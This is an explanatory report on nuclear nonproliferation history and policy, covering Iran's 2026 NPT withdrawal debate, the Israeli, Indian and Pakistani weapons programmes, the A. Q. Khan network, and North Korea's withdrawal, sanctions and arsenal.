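Iranian officials have threatened to leave the NPT before, usually to put pressure on other governments. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, sees signs that the idea is more than a tactic. A recent book by the former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian describes a conversation in April 2019 with Javad Zarif, then foreign minister. Zarif had proposed suspending Iran's commitments under the treaty while opening direct talks with Trump.

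The current campaign to leave the NPT began in the summer of 2026. By late August a withdrawal bill was before parliament, and on 20 September another member filed one with the highest degree of urgency. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving. Press TV's opinion article *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026) attributes such calls to a collapse of confidence in safeguards. The government has been more careful. In November it assured the IAEA of its "firm commitment" to resume safeguards once conditions allow, as Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported. By early December Iran had not given the three months' notice that Article X requires.

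Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that higher officials had ruled out withdrawal and that he thought Iran should leave the treaty only once it has a nuclear weapon, according to the Egyptian site Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). He warned that merely announcing a withdrawal could bring further harm to Iran. The threat of force may therefore be helping to keep Iran in the treaty. But if other officials think as he does, Iran's continued membership is poor evidence that it intends to remain without nuclear weapons.

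## Israel, India and Pakistan: weapons built outside the treaty

Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. But Israel and India had promised some of their suppliers to use what they bought only for peaceful purposes, and both then used it to make plutonium for bombs. The United States tried at one time or another to stop all three programmes, but ended up tolerating all three arsenals.

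### Dimona

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, began looking into nuclear weapons in 1955. In *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, Cohen and Burr (2025) describe the project as a pledge, shaped by the memory of the Holocaust, that Israel's survival would never again be in doubt. When the secret project became public in December 1960, an Israeli treasury official gave a more immediate reason for it, calling it a deterrent against the country's Arab neighbours.

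Ben-Gurion gave the task to Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defence ministry. The head of Israel's atomic energy commission wanted to develop the technology at home, but Peres thought Israel should buy as complete a package as possible. Israel first asked the United States for a 10-megawatt reactor and 10 tons of heavy water. American officials replied that such a reactor could make plutonium and would need stricter safeguards, and Israel dropped the request.

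France was more willing, and in 1956 it agreed to sell Israel a small research reactor. That autumn France, Britain and Israel attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, and the Soviet Union threatened all three with nuclear weapons. The crisis strengthened France's own plans for a bomb and persuaded it to help Israel get one. In October 1957 Peres signed for a much larger reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert. The deal also included an underground reprocessing plant, which very few people on either side knew about.

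The reactor needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy water slows the neutrons in a chain reaction while absorbing far fewer of them than ordinary water does, so a country with enough of it can run a reactor on natural uranium, without enriching it first. Norway sold Israel 20 tons in 1959, from a surplus in Britain, in return for a pledge of peaceful use and a right to inspect. In a private letter, the head of Norway's atomic energy institute had already described the reactor it was meant for as a 40-megawatt "production reactor". Reactors like this make roughly 1 gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. Running at full power for 250 days a year, a 40-megawatt reactor would make about 10 kg a year, a little more than one significant quantity.

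The United States supplied a small research reactor at Soreq under Atoms for Peace, which turned out to help Israel conceal the reactor at Dimona. In 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor to an American diplomat, and analysts in Washington assumed he meant the one at Soreq. They learned about Dimona only in the summer of 1960, from an employee of the company building the Soreq reactor. In September the American ambassador's party flew near the site in a helicopter and asked what it was, and the Israeli treasury official with them said it was a textile plant.

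Cohen and Burr (2015), in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, think the project might not have survived if the United States had discovered it a year or two earlier, because Washington could have pressed France and Norway to pull out. That seems right, since Israel could not easily have replaced either supplier and by the end of 1960 had much of what it needed from them.

### Eight visits in eight years

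American scientists visited Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969. Seven of the visits came after President Kennedy forced Israel to accept regular ones in 1963. Israeli staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. They concealed the six-storey underground reprocessing plant and presented Dimona as a place to train people for a future nuclear power industry.

Israel had finished the reprocessing plant at Dimona by 1965 and was producing weapons-grade plutonium in 1966. An American team that toured Dimona in April 1967 reported that it had no reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. Just before the Six-Day War that June, Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices in case it faced destruction and needed to demonstrate one.

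An American intelligence report of December 1960 had listed a plutonium separation plant as part of the project, but later estimates treated the plant as something Israel had yet to decide on. Cohen and Burr can't explain why. In March 1967 the State Department had a report from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel had finished or was about to finish a separation plant at Dimona, and could assemble weapons within six to eight weeks. It isn't clear whether anyone told the April team.

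These visits were much weaker than IAEA safeguards. After the last one, in 1969, the participants complained that their own government was not prepared to support a real inspection, in which they could ask direct questions. Israel also benefited from the uncertainty. President Johnson wanted to assure Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that the visits had found nothing, but Prime Minister Levi Eshkol objected because he preferred to keep Nasser guessing, according to the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception*.

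### What it meant to "introduce" nuclear weapons

From 1965 Israel repeatedly promised not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, was negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets to Israel and asked its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what "introduce" meant. Rabin's personal view was that a country introduces nuclear weapons when it tests one or publicly acknowledges having them. Under that definition, Israel could have the bomb without breaking its promise. Warnke thought having all the parts was enough to count as introducing them. President Johnson told Warnke to back off, and each government kept its own interpretation.

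Officials in the new Nixon administration reopened the question of Israel's weapons programme. Burr and Cohen (2014) describe a near consensus among them that Israel should sign the NPT and stop the programme. The Pentagon wanted to hold back the Phantom jets if Israel refused. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, warned in July 1969 that without such pressure the United States would be part of "a conspiracy with Israel". Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, supported some of this but wrote on a draft memorandum that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

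Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage. Packard and a colleague still presented the American demands to Rabin at the end of July, but they had no means of pressing him to accept.

On 26 September 1969 Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone. No record of the conversation has surfaced in either country, but later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test or declare a weapon, and that Nixon agreed to stop pressing Israel. The following February Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the NPT, and the White House ended the visits to Dimona. In 1975, according to Cohen and Burr, the State Department refused to tell Congress it was certain that Israel had the bomb, though American intelligence was convinced that it did. No president since has acknowledged the understanding or the weapons.

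Historians still don't know exactly why Nixon overruled so many advisers. One possible explanation, found in Kissinger's draft, is that nothing might stop the programme and a secret Israeli bomb would do less harm than a public one. Nixon also cared little for the treaty. In February 1969 he had decided to ratify it but forbidden officials to pressure other countries to join.

### India's peaceful explosion

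India had a civilian nuclear programme before it had a weapons programme, though its leaders may not have seen much difference between the two. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru and Homi Bhabha used peaceful work as a cover for plants that could serve a weapons programme if India ever needed one, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Legacy of India's Nuclear Weapons Test*.

China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, which gave India an obvious reason to want a bomb. But State Department analysts wrote in 1972 that an Indian test would have "negligible" strategic value, because India was years away from being able to threaten China. They thought India's strongest incentive might be the status of a nuclear power. Domestic politics also mattered, and Indian leaders had probably heard that Pakistan had decided in early 1972 to build a bomb.

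The plutonium came from CIRUS, the Canadian-supplied reactor, which used American heavy water. Under the 1956 heavy water agreement, India was to use the water for research into atomic energy "for peaceful purposes", a phrase that India and its suppliers understood differently. According to the National Security Archive, India insisted that it was free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions. This position was more plausible then than it sounds now, because several governments in the 1960s and 1970s seriously considered using nuclear explosives for digging canals or mining. In 1970 the United States told India that it would not accept a nuclear explosion as a peaceful use of plutonium from CIRUS. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave India a similar warning directly.

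India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. That day, an American diplomat in New Delhi reviewed earlier Indian statements to see whether officials had lied. The resulting cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), found "no dissimulation", since officials had admitted to studying such explosions without revealing what they would do. It also cited a Canadian regulator's 1972 opinion that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

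The suppliers had done little more than issue warnings. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) shows that the White House was preoccupied with Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union. In early 1972, a series of secret reports that India was about to test a nuclear device led to a study of how to prevent a test. The study reached Kissinger that September, but he did not act on it.

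American officials weren't optimistic about preventing an Indian test. The United States had sided with Pakistan in the 1971 war, and they feared that a visible American effort might bring the test forward. In June 1972 a Japanese diplomat told American officials that India had decided to test, and correctly named the Thar Desert as the site. The officials discounted the report because it was not the official view of Japan's foreign ministry.

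After India's test, Canada stopped supplying it with reactor fuel and equipment. The Soviet Union had tried to discourage India from testing, but it replaced Canada as the supplier. The United States penalized India later, through a 1978 law that made nuclear cooperation conditional on full-scope safeguards and so ended cooperation with India, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel, India, and Pakistan*.

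India's test seems to have helped the NPT in the short run. O'Mahoney finds that it spurred the treaty's supporters in the United States and Canada to put pressure on holdouts such as Italy, Japan and South Korea, which helped bring them into the treaty within two years. India took the basic decision to produce weapons only in the 1980s.

### The 1998 tests and the 2008 exemption

India tested again on 11 and 13 May 1998, this time openly as a weapons power, and Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May. The UN Security Council condemned both countries and called on them to end their weapons programmes. American law required sanctions, but Congress soon let the president waive many of them. President George W. Bush lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

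Bush then went much further for India, which Washington increasingly saw as a counterweight to China. In July 2005 he and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed that India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. In return, the United States would resume nuclear trade with India and try to change the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. Those rules required full-scope safeguards, which India could not accept without opening its weapons plants to inspectors.

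The group granted India an exemption by consensus on 6 September 2008. Six governments had vocally opposed the deal, and the peace organisation WILPF accused the United States of strong-arming them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008) sets out the terms. Members may sell India nuclear goods for peaceful use in safeguarded civilian plants. The group's separate conditions on sensitive exports, such as enrichment equipment, still apply. India, for its part, had promised to:

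- accept the Additional Protocol for its civilian plants;
- keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lacked it;
- bring its export controls into line with the group's;
- continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing.

The statement does not directly say what happens if India tests again, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) pointed out. Any member can call for consultations if it thinks circumstances have changed. But the group decides by consensus, so India might keep some of its suppliers after a test.

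In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), Singh welcomed the end of a "technology denial regime". The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the group's decision on India "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions".

WILPF's claim that the exemption violates the NPT is doubtful, because Article III requires only that exporters ensure safeguards on the material involved, and the exemption keeps those. Critics have a stronger argument about uranium. India mines little of it, so importing fuel for power stations leaves more domestic uranium for bombs, even if inspectors account for every imported kilogram. India's arsenal has kept growing, though it is hard to know how much of the growth depended on imports. SIPRI estimates that 12 of India's warheads now sit on missiles in peacetime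 (National Herald, *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, says SIPRI*, 2026). But India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and so has kept the promise that mattered most to many of the suppliers.

### Pakistan's two routes

President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto decided to build a bomb in January 1972, a few weeks after Pakistan lost a war with India and, with it, the territory that became Bangladesh. India's test in 1974 made the project more urgent but cannot have started it.

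Pakistan first planned to use plutonium and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States pressed France to cancel the sale, and France did so in 1978. By then Pakistan was also pursuing uranium enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to the enrichment company Urenco and had seen its centrifuge designs. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copies of the designs and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers, and Pakistan began buying parts in Europe that no export control list covered. US pressure stopped the French sale, but Pakistan did not need the plant for its first weapons.

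China also helped. Khan later said that it gave Pakistan a bomb design and about 50 kg of highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s, enough for two weapons. China has never confirmed this, but it had an obvious interest in India having a second nuclear-armed neighbour.

The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a base for supplying the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, said the United States still objected to the nuclear programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being" (quoted in the forum introduced by Maddux).

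Under President Reagan, Congress waived the sanctions in 1981 and approved $3.2 billion in aid over six years. From 1985, the Pressler amendment allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush certified this every year until October 1990, when Bush declined and the aid stopped. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989. Pakistan probably had a usable device before then, so the timing of the cutoff fits the end of the Afghan war better than it fits Pakistan's progress on the bomb.

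The Soviet Union was just as flexible. After its relations with Pakistan soured over Afghanistan, it gave India a "green light" to plan an attack on Pakistani nuclear sites, according to Hungarian documents described by the National Security Archive.

### The Khan network

Khan had built a network of foreign firms and middlemen to buy centrifuge parts for Pakistan, and from the late 1980s he used it to sell them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*, his customers, Iran, Libya and North Korea, could buy components, designs for Pakistan's older centrifuges and for better ones, and in some cases complete machines. The network also sold a weapon design and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin.

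The largest order was a plant of 10,000 centrifuges for Libya, which RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* estimates would have required about a million parts. Pakistan's own laboratory could hardly have supplied that many unnoticed, so the network divided the work among private firms. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* says investigators later identified about half a dozen key workshops, which the network chose by the type of part it needed.

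A factory in Malaysia machined centrifuge components. A company in South Africa built a system to operate an array of 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Goods passed through Dubai, where the network could change the paperwork.

This arrangement got around supplier controls because neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and a firm could make one component without knowing what the whole machine was for. Dawn reported that Malaysian police cleared the company that owned the Malaysian factory and suggested that the IAEA investigate several Europeans instead. The police also found that Khan and his associate Abu Tahir had met Libyan representatives in Istanbul as early as 1997.

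The customers had reason to keep the source secret. The journalist Corera recounts that Olli Heinonen, an IAEA inspector, asked an Iranian official how the country had advanced so quickly. The official credited "information off the internet", which Heinonen knew was impossible.

American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by about 2000 but kept watching it for several more years. In August 2003 five containers of centrifuge parts left Malaysia. Sanger and Bonner report in the *New York Times* that satellites tracked them to Dubai, where someone relabelled them "used machinery" and put them on a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. In October the authorities diverted the ship to Taranto in Italy and removed the cargo. Libya, which was already talking to Britain and the United States about its weapons programmes, renounced them that December, and its records and equipment exposed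 much of the rest of the network.

Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had acted without the government's authority. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day and put him under house arrest, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. How much the army knew is still disputed. Some of the sales involved cargo flights and complete machines from a military programme, so it is hard to believe that nobody in authority noticed. In April 2004 the UN Security Council required all states, including those outside the suppliers' group, to control exports of this kind.

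### Untested and undeclared

In *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) find that the United States tried to stop the Israeli, Pakistani and South African nuclear weapons programmes and, when that failed, sought deals to keep each country from testing, declaring or completing its weapons, or passing nuclear material to others. It wanted to avoid provoking the countries' neighbours and to protect the credibility of its wider nonproliferation policy. Many scholars have instead treated the three countries as cases in which the United States set that policy aside.

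Verdier's payoffs help explain why a government would change its demands. Suppose again that a bomb is worth 10 to a state and costs 4 to build. Before the state builds it, any penalty above 6 makes building it not worthwhile. Afterwards the 4 is already spent, so only a penalty above 10 would persuade the state to disarm. The state gives up much less by keeping quiet, because a bomb that everyone suspects it has still deters. A modest reward, such as jets or an end to awkward questions, may therefore persuade it to keep quiet when no available threat would make it disarm.

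Nuti thinks Rabinowitz and Miller make American policy look too consistent. Rabinowitz's earlier book, *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, shows that Carter took the treaty seriously while Nixon and Reagan were more willing to bargain. Nuti also thinks the United States clearly put Cold War strategy ahead of nonproliferation whenever the two conflicted. Another reviewer in the forum, Julia Macdonald, suspects the United States would have gone further, such as by withholding the Phantoms, if Israel had been less valuable to it.

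The record for 1969 supports Macdonald. The Pentagon had a plan for real pressure, but Nixon rejected it before anyone had tried it. This doesn't refute Rabinowitz and Miller, since a promise not to test was still worth having, but Washington settled for the deal with Israel after deciding not to make the sacrifices that prevention required. No one can say that pressure would have succeeded, because Israel had built its first devices two years earlier.

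The deals have had mixed results. Israel has gone 57 years without acknowledging a test or declaring that it has nuclear weapons. Pakistan held back for about a decade after it could build a bomb, then tested seventeen days after India did. India had no such deal with the United States, and its tests removed Pakistan's main reason for restraint. By then the United States had also cut off most of the aid it might have threatened to withdraw. The deal with Pakistan also failed badly at keeping the technology from spreading further.

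### Whether the exceptions weakened the rules

If Miller is right that sanctions deter when governments can predict them, every waiver weakens deterrence somewhat. Other governments could conclude from Pakistan's treatment in the 1980s that a strategically useful country would keep its aid, and from India's that a large enough country would eventually be forgiven. India now has access to civilian nuclear trade, which other countries got by giving up the right to nuclear weapons. India's exemption also made it awkward for the suppliers to object when China sold more reactors to Pakistan.

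The exceptions also look selective. In an H-Diplo/ISSF forum on Miller's work, the historian Jayita Sarkar asks whether American fears had a North–South dimension, since the Chinese and Indian tests alarmed American officials in a way British, French and Israeli weapons never did. A nonproliferation policy that depends on who has the bomb is hard to present to other governments as a rule that applies to every country.

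The Khan network is the most concrete harm critics can cite, because it sold to two treaty members that later caused crises and to a third, Libya, that came close to buying an entire enrichment plant. It is less clear that American toleration was responsible. The network first sold to Iran in the late 1980s, when Pakistan depended heavily on American aid and Washington barely used the leverage this gave it. But Libya placed its much larger order after 1997, years after the aid had ended. Cutting Pakistan off did not stop Khan, and it may have left the United States with less influence over the government that employed him.

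Those who think the exceptions contained the damage can answer that the bomb spread to fewer states than feared. Pakistan followed India, but no treaty member withdrew because of Israel's bomb, India's tests or the 2008 exemption. In 1963 McNamara thought Egypt was fairly keen on a bomb, but it ratified the NPT in 1981, when Israel's arsenal was already an open secret. Brands suggests that American pressure may have helped keep Israel from openly declaring its weapons, which would have caused instability. An Egyptian government could tolerate a suspected Israeli bomb more easily than a declared one.

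Despite the silence about Israel's weapons, Iraq, Libya and Syria all went on to seek their own, partly because of Israel. Still, the argument for containment is fairly good in Israel's case and much weaker in Pakistan's. It hardly applies to India's 2008 exemption, because India's weapons had been public for ten years. The suppliers gave up their main penalty for staying outside the treaty in exchange for inspections of some Indian reactors and a promise of stricter export controls.

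## North Korea: a treaty member that left

Unlike Israel, India and Pakistan, North Korea joined the NPT, in 1985, before it built nuclear weapons. It let inspectors in from 1992, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments tried inspections, aid, sanctions and the threat of war, and some of these worked for a while.

### A reactor from published designs

North Korea's nuclear programme began with Soviet help at the end of the 1950s. Its scientists trained at Dubna, a research institute near Moscow, and the Soviet Union supplied a small research reactor for a new complex at Yongbyon. That reactor came under inspection in 1977, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

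North Korea itself built the reactor that mattered for the bomb. It started up in 1986, was rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, and resembled a British design whose details Britain had made public. It ran on natural uranium and used graphite to slow the neutrons. North Korea could produce both materials, so it needed very little that supplier controls could block.

The first instrument used to restrain North Korea was a Soviet offer to build power reactors if it joined the NPT, which it did on 12 December 1985. Under the treaty, a new member has eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. North Korea took more than six years, partly because it objected to American nuclear weapons in South Korea, and faced no penalty for the delay. The United States withdrew those weapons in 1991, and the safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed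 without delivering the power reactors, and North Korea had almost finished a reprocessing plant.

### The plutonium that did not match

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and said it had reprocessed reactor fuel only once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly a hundredth of a significant quantity. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. By July they could see that the plutonium matched neither the stated history of the fuel nor the waste, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

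Analysts can tell when plutonium was reprocessed from how much of its plutonium-241 has decayed into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so any in a sample has built up since then. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, so about 5 per cent of it decays within one year, 9 per cent within two and 13 or 14 per cent within three. Material from a single batch should give a single date, but the North Korean samples pointed to separate batches in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

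This showed the inspectors that more plutonium existed, but the IAEA could not determine whether the amount was "grams or kilograms". In a conference document published by the United Nations (1995), North Korea explained that scientists had poured solution from a 1975 experiment into the waste tank. It also said that inspectors had admitted a possible calculation error.

More waste samples could have settled the question, and the IAEA suspected that two sites at Yongbyon held waste. Inspectors had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building also had a basement. North Korea refused a second visit, arguing that the site was military and that the IAEA was using intelligence from another country.

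On 9 February 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea for a special inspection, using that power for the first time, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, blaming American nuclear threats and the IAEA's partiality. The IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council only called on North Korea to reconsider, and China abstained from the vote.

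Inspectors had used a few samples to detect a false declaration within months. But inspectors cannot enter a building if the host government refuses, and the Security Council was not prepared to compel North Korea to admit them. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it. North Korea went on obstructing inspections for another year, according to the United Nations.

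### Why the United States did not bomb Yongbyon

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor. The IAEA wanted it to record where each rod had been, which would have helped show whether the reactor had held earlier fuel. North Korea unloaded them in a way that destroyed this evidence. The rods contained 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, between three and four significant quantities.

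The Clinton administration sought UN sanctions and studied an air strike on Yongbyon. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. This was a serious threat because about half of South Korea's people live in or around Seoul, which is about 50 km from the border and within range of North Korean artillery. American military planners told Clinton that a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first ninety days.

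A strike would probably have destroyed the reactor at Yongbyon, but no one could be confident that the fighting would stay there. Israel had faced no comparable risk when it bombed Osirak. The danger of a wider war therefore protected North Korea from attack years before it had nuclear weapons.

### The Agreed Framework

Former US president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994, and Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, agreed to a freeze. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October.

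| Stage | North Korea | United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | shut the reactor and the reprocessing plant, stop building two larger reactors, let the IAEA monitor the freeze, stay in the NPT | 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, steps towards normal relations |
| Before key nuclear parts arrive | let the IAEA settle the 1992 discrepancy | build a significant part of the new power station |
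| As the new reactors are finished | send the fuel rods abroad, dismantle the old plants | two light-water power reactors, with a target date of 2003 |

Light-water reactors are less convenient for making bomb material, and North Korea would have had to import enriched fuel for them. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the cost of more than $4 billion.

The rule of thumb used earlier for Dimona gives a rough estimate of how much plutonium production the freeze prevented. The working reactor produced about 20 megawatts of heat, so it could make about 5 kg of plutonium a year. The two unfinished reactors, designed for roughly 200 and 800 megawatts, could have made about 50 and 200 kg a year. Together, the three could have produced about 32 significant quantities a year.

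Defenders of the Agreed Framework point out that inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and the plutonium plants remained shut for eight years. In 2002 North Korea had at most enough plutonium for one or two bombs, all of it from before the deal. Without the freeze it could have reprocessed the 8,000 rods and made another 40 kg of plutonium in the small reactor, for a total of eight or nine significant quantities. Their case is weaker for the larger reactors, which North Korea might never have finished because its economy collapsed in the 1990s.

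Critics answer that the United States rewarded a government that had broken its obligations. The deal postponed the inspections that would have shown how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, and it left the rods in the country. The fuel oil also helped the government through a famine. Meanwhile, North Korea was buying centrifuge technology from the Khan network.

### The dispute over enrichment

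In October 2002 American officials visiting Pyongyang told their hosts they knew about a secret enrichment programme. The Americans came away convinced that a North Korean official had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and, on 10 January 2003, announced that it would leave the NPT the next day.

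The deal had already been failing on both sides. Republicans in Congress disliked it, oil deliveries were often late, and builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002. North Korea had reason to doubt it would ever get the reactors, though it had begun to cheat well before then.

The critics were right about the cheating, but the enrichment programme was probably much less advanced than American officials feared. In late 2002 the CIA expected North Korea to have a plant by the middle of the decade that could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year. Outsiders first saw a working plant in November 2010, when North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. The plant's stated capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year would yield about one and a half significant quantities annually.

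North Korea could get plutonium much sooner, because it could reprocess the 8,000 rods as soon as the inspectors left, and it did so in 2003. Ending the deal over the slower uranium program therefore reopened a faster route to a bomb. On this record, the freeze was worth having, and its worst defect was that it left the rods in North Korea.

### Six tests and six rounds of sanctions

The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, and the Council took no action. China hosted talks among six countries, at which North Korea promised in September 2005 to abandon all its nuclear weapons, but it tested one thirteen months later. The yields below are estimates from outside North Korea, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

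| Test | Yield | Main UN measures that followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | under 1 | bans on heavy arms, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods |
| May 2009 | a few | a ban on all arms exports, searches of suspicious cargo |
| February 2013 | about 10 | limits on banking and cash transfers |
| January 2016 | about 10 | searches of all cargo, limits on coal and iron exports |
| September 2016 | 15–25 | a cap on coal exports |
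| September 2017 | over 100 | a ban on textile exports, a cap on oil imports |

Negotiators tried aid once more in 2007, when North Korea shut Yongbyon again in return for fuel and readmitted inspectors. The talks broke down over how to verify North Korea's declaration, and it expelled the inspectors in April 2009.

China voted for every round of sanctions, but it handled most of North Korea's trade and did not want the government to fall. A collapse could send refugees into China and put an American ally on its border. So China resisted measures that might have threatened the government's survival, and kept supplying oil.

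The common explanation that sanctions failed because North Korea had little left to lose fits its trade with the United States better than its trade with China. It barely traded with the United States, so it was never the sort of state that Miller thinks American threats deter. But when China enforced the 2017 sanctions, North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than four-fifths in a year. North Korea urgently needed sanctions relief when Kim Jong Un met President Trump in 2018 and 2019, according to Hankyoreh's *Is Trump about to undo US policy on North Korea's denuclearization?* (2026). In Hanoi, Kim offered to close Yongbyon if the UN lifted its main economic sanctions, but Trump wanted more and the talks failed.

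Sanctions strong enough to hurt North Korea thus came eleven years after its first nuclear test. By then it had paid for its weapons and had missiles that could probably reach American cities.

### North Korea in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads and has enough fissile material for at least 90. Other figures vary widely. President Trump said 57 in August. The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, gave a range of 80 to 120 the next day, then explained that the range came from private institutes. Daily Sabah's *North Korea expanding ability to build nuclear weapons* quotes the IAEA's director general as saying "a few dozen warheads".

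No inspector has been in the country since 2009, so the IAEA relies on satellite images and published information. North Korea probably enriches uranium at Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong. It finished the exterior of another extension at Yongbyon in late October, about six weeks after starting it, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Export controls can do less to limit the programme than they once could. In 2013 Kemp found signs in North Korean technical journals and propaganda that the country was learning to make centrifuge parts itself. Kemp told MIT News that fewer imports would also make it harder for intelligence agencies to judge how fast the programme was growing.

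Russia has become North Korea's second protector, alongside China. The two countries signed a partnership treaty in 2024. According to figures in Euromaidan Press' *North Korea's troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*, North Korea has sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles, 9 million shells and rockets, and more than 11,000 troops. It has received fuel and weapons in return. China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Pyongyang in June 2026.

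The UN sanctions remain in force, but the UN's Panel of Experts, which monitored them, disbanded in April 2024 after Russia vetoed its renewal. The United States and ten partners then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) explains that the old panel had Russian and Chinese members and worked directly under a Security Council committee. The new team is voluntary and can publish its findings, but a government that dislikes them can more easily call them partisan.

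The team still produces detailed work. For MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), it gave 35 countries advance notice about North Korean workers within their borders. North Korea has also found income that trade sanctions do not block. The US State Department says the country stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026). By comparison, North Korea's recorded exports in 2016, before the harshest sanctions, were worth less than $3 billion.

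The nuclear-armed states no longer agree that North Korea should disarm. In March the United States, Japan and South Korea reaffirmed their commitment to "complete denuclearization" in the *Trilateral Statement delivered by the United States* (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, 2026). The European Union makes the same demand in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026), and objects that Russian officials now call denuclearization a "closed issue". Flatoff and Kimball report that a paragraph on North Korea's weapons was cut from the final draft of this year's NPT review conference document, apparently because Russia objected.

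Trump's position is unclear. In August he ordered smaller joint exercises with South Korea, but when reporters asked whether denuclearisation was his goal in meeting Kim, he said he didn't want to talk about it. CBS News' *Trump says he expects to meet again with North Korea's Kim* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that denuclearisation was his goal. Kim ignored an offer to meet during Trump's November trip to Asia and days later called for more weapons while visiting plants that make nuclear material, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026).

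### Withdrawal in practice

North Korea argued in 2003 that it owed only one more day's notice of withdrawal, because it had used up the rest of its three months in 1993. The NPT does not address pausing a notice and resuming it ten years later, and its members have never ruled on the argument.

North Korea got little of its nuclear technology through treaty membership, although people often cite it as a state that collected the technology as a member and then left with it. It got its research reactor before it joined, built the next one from public information, and bought centrifuge technology from smugglers. It never received the power reactors it was promised in 1985 and 1994. A member with a large civilian enrichment plant could exploit the treaty much more directly.

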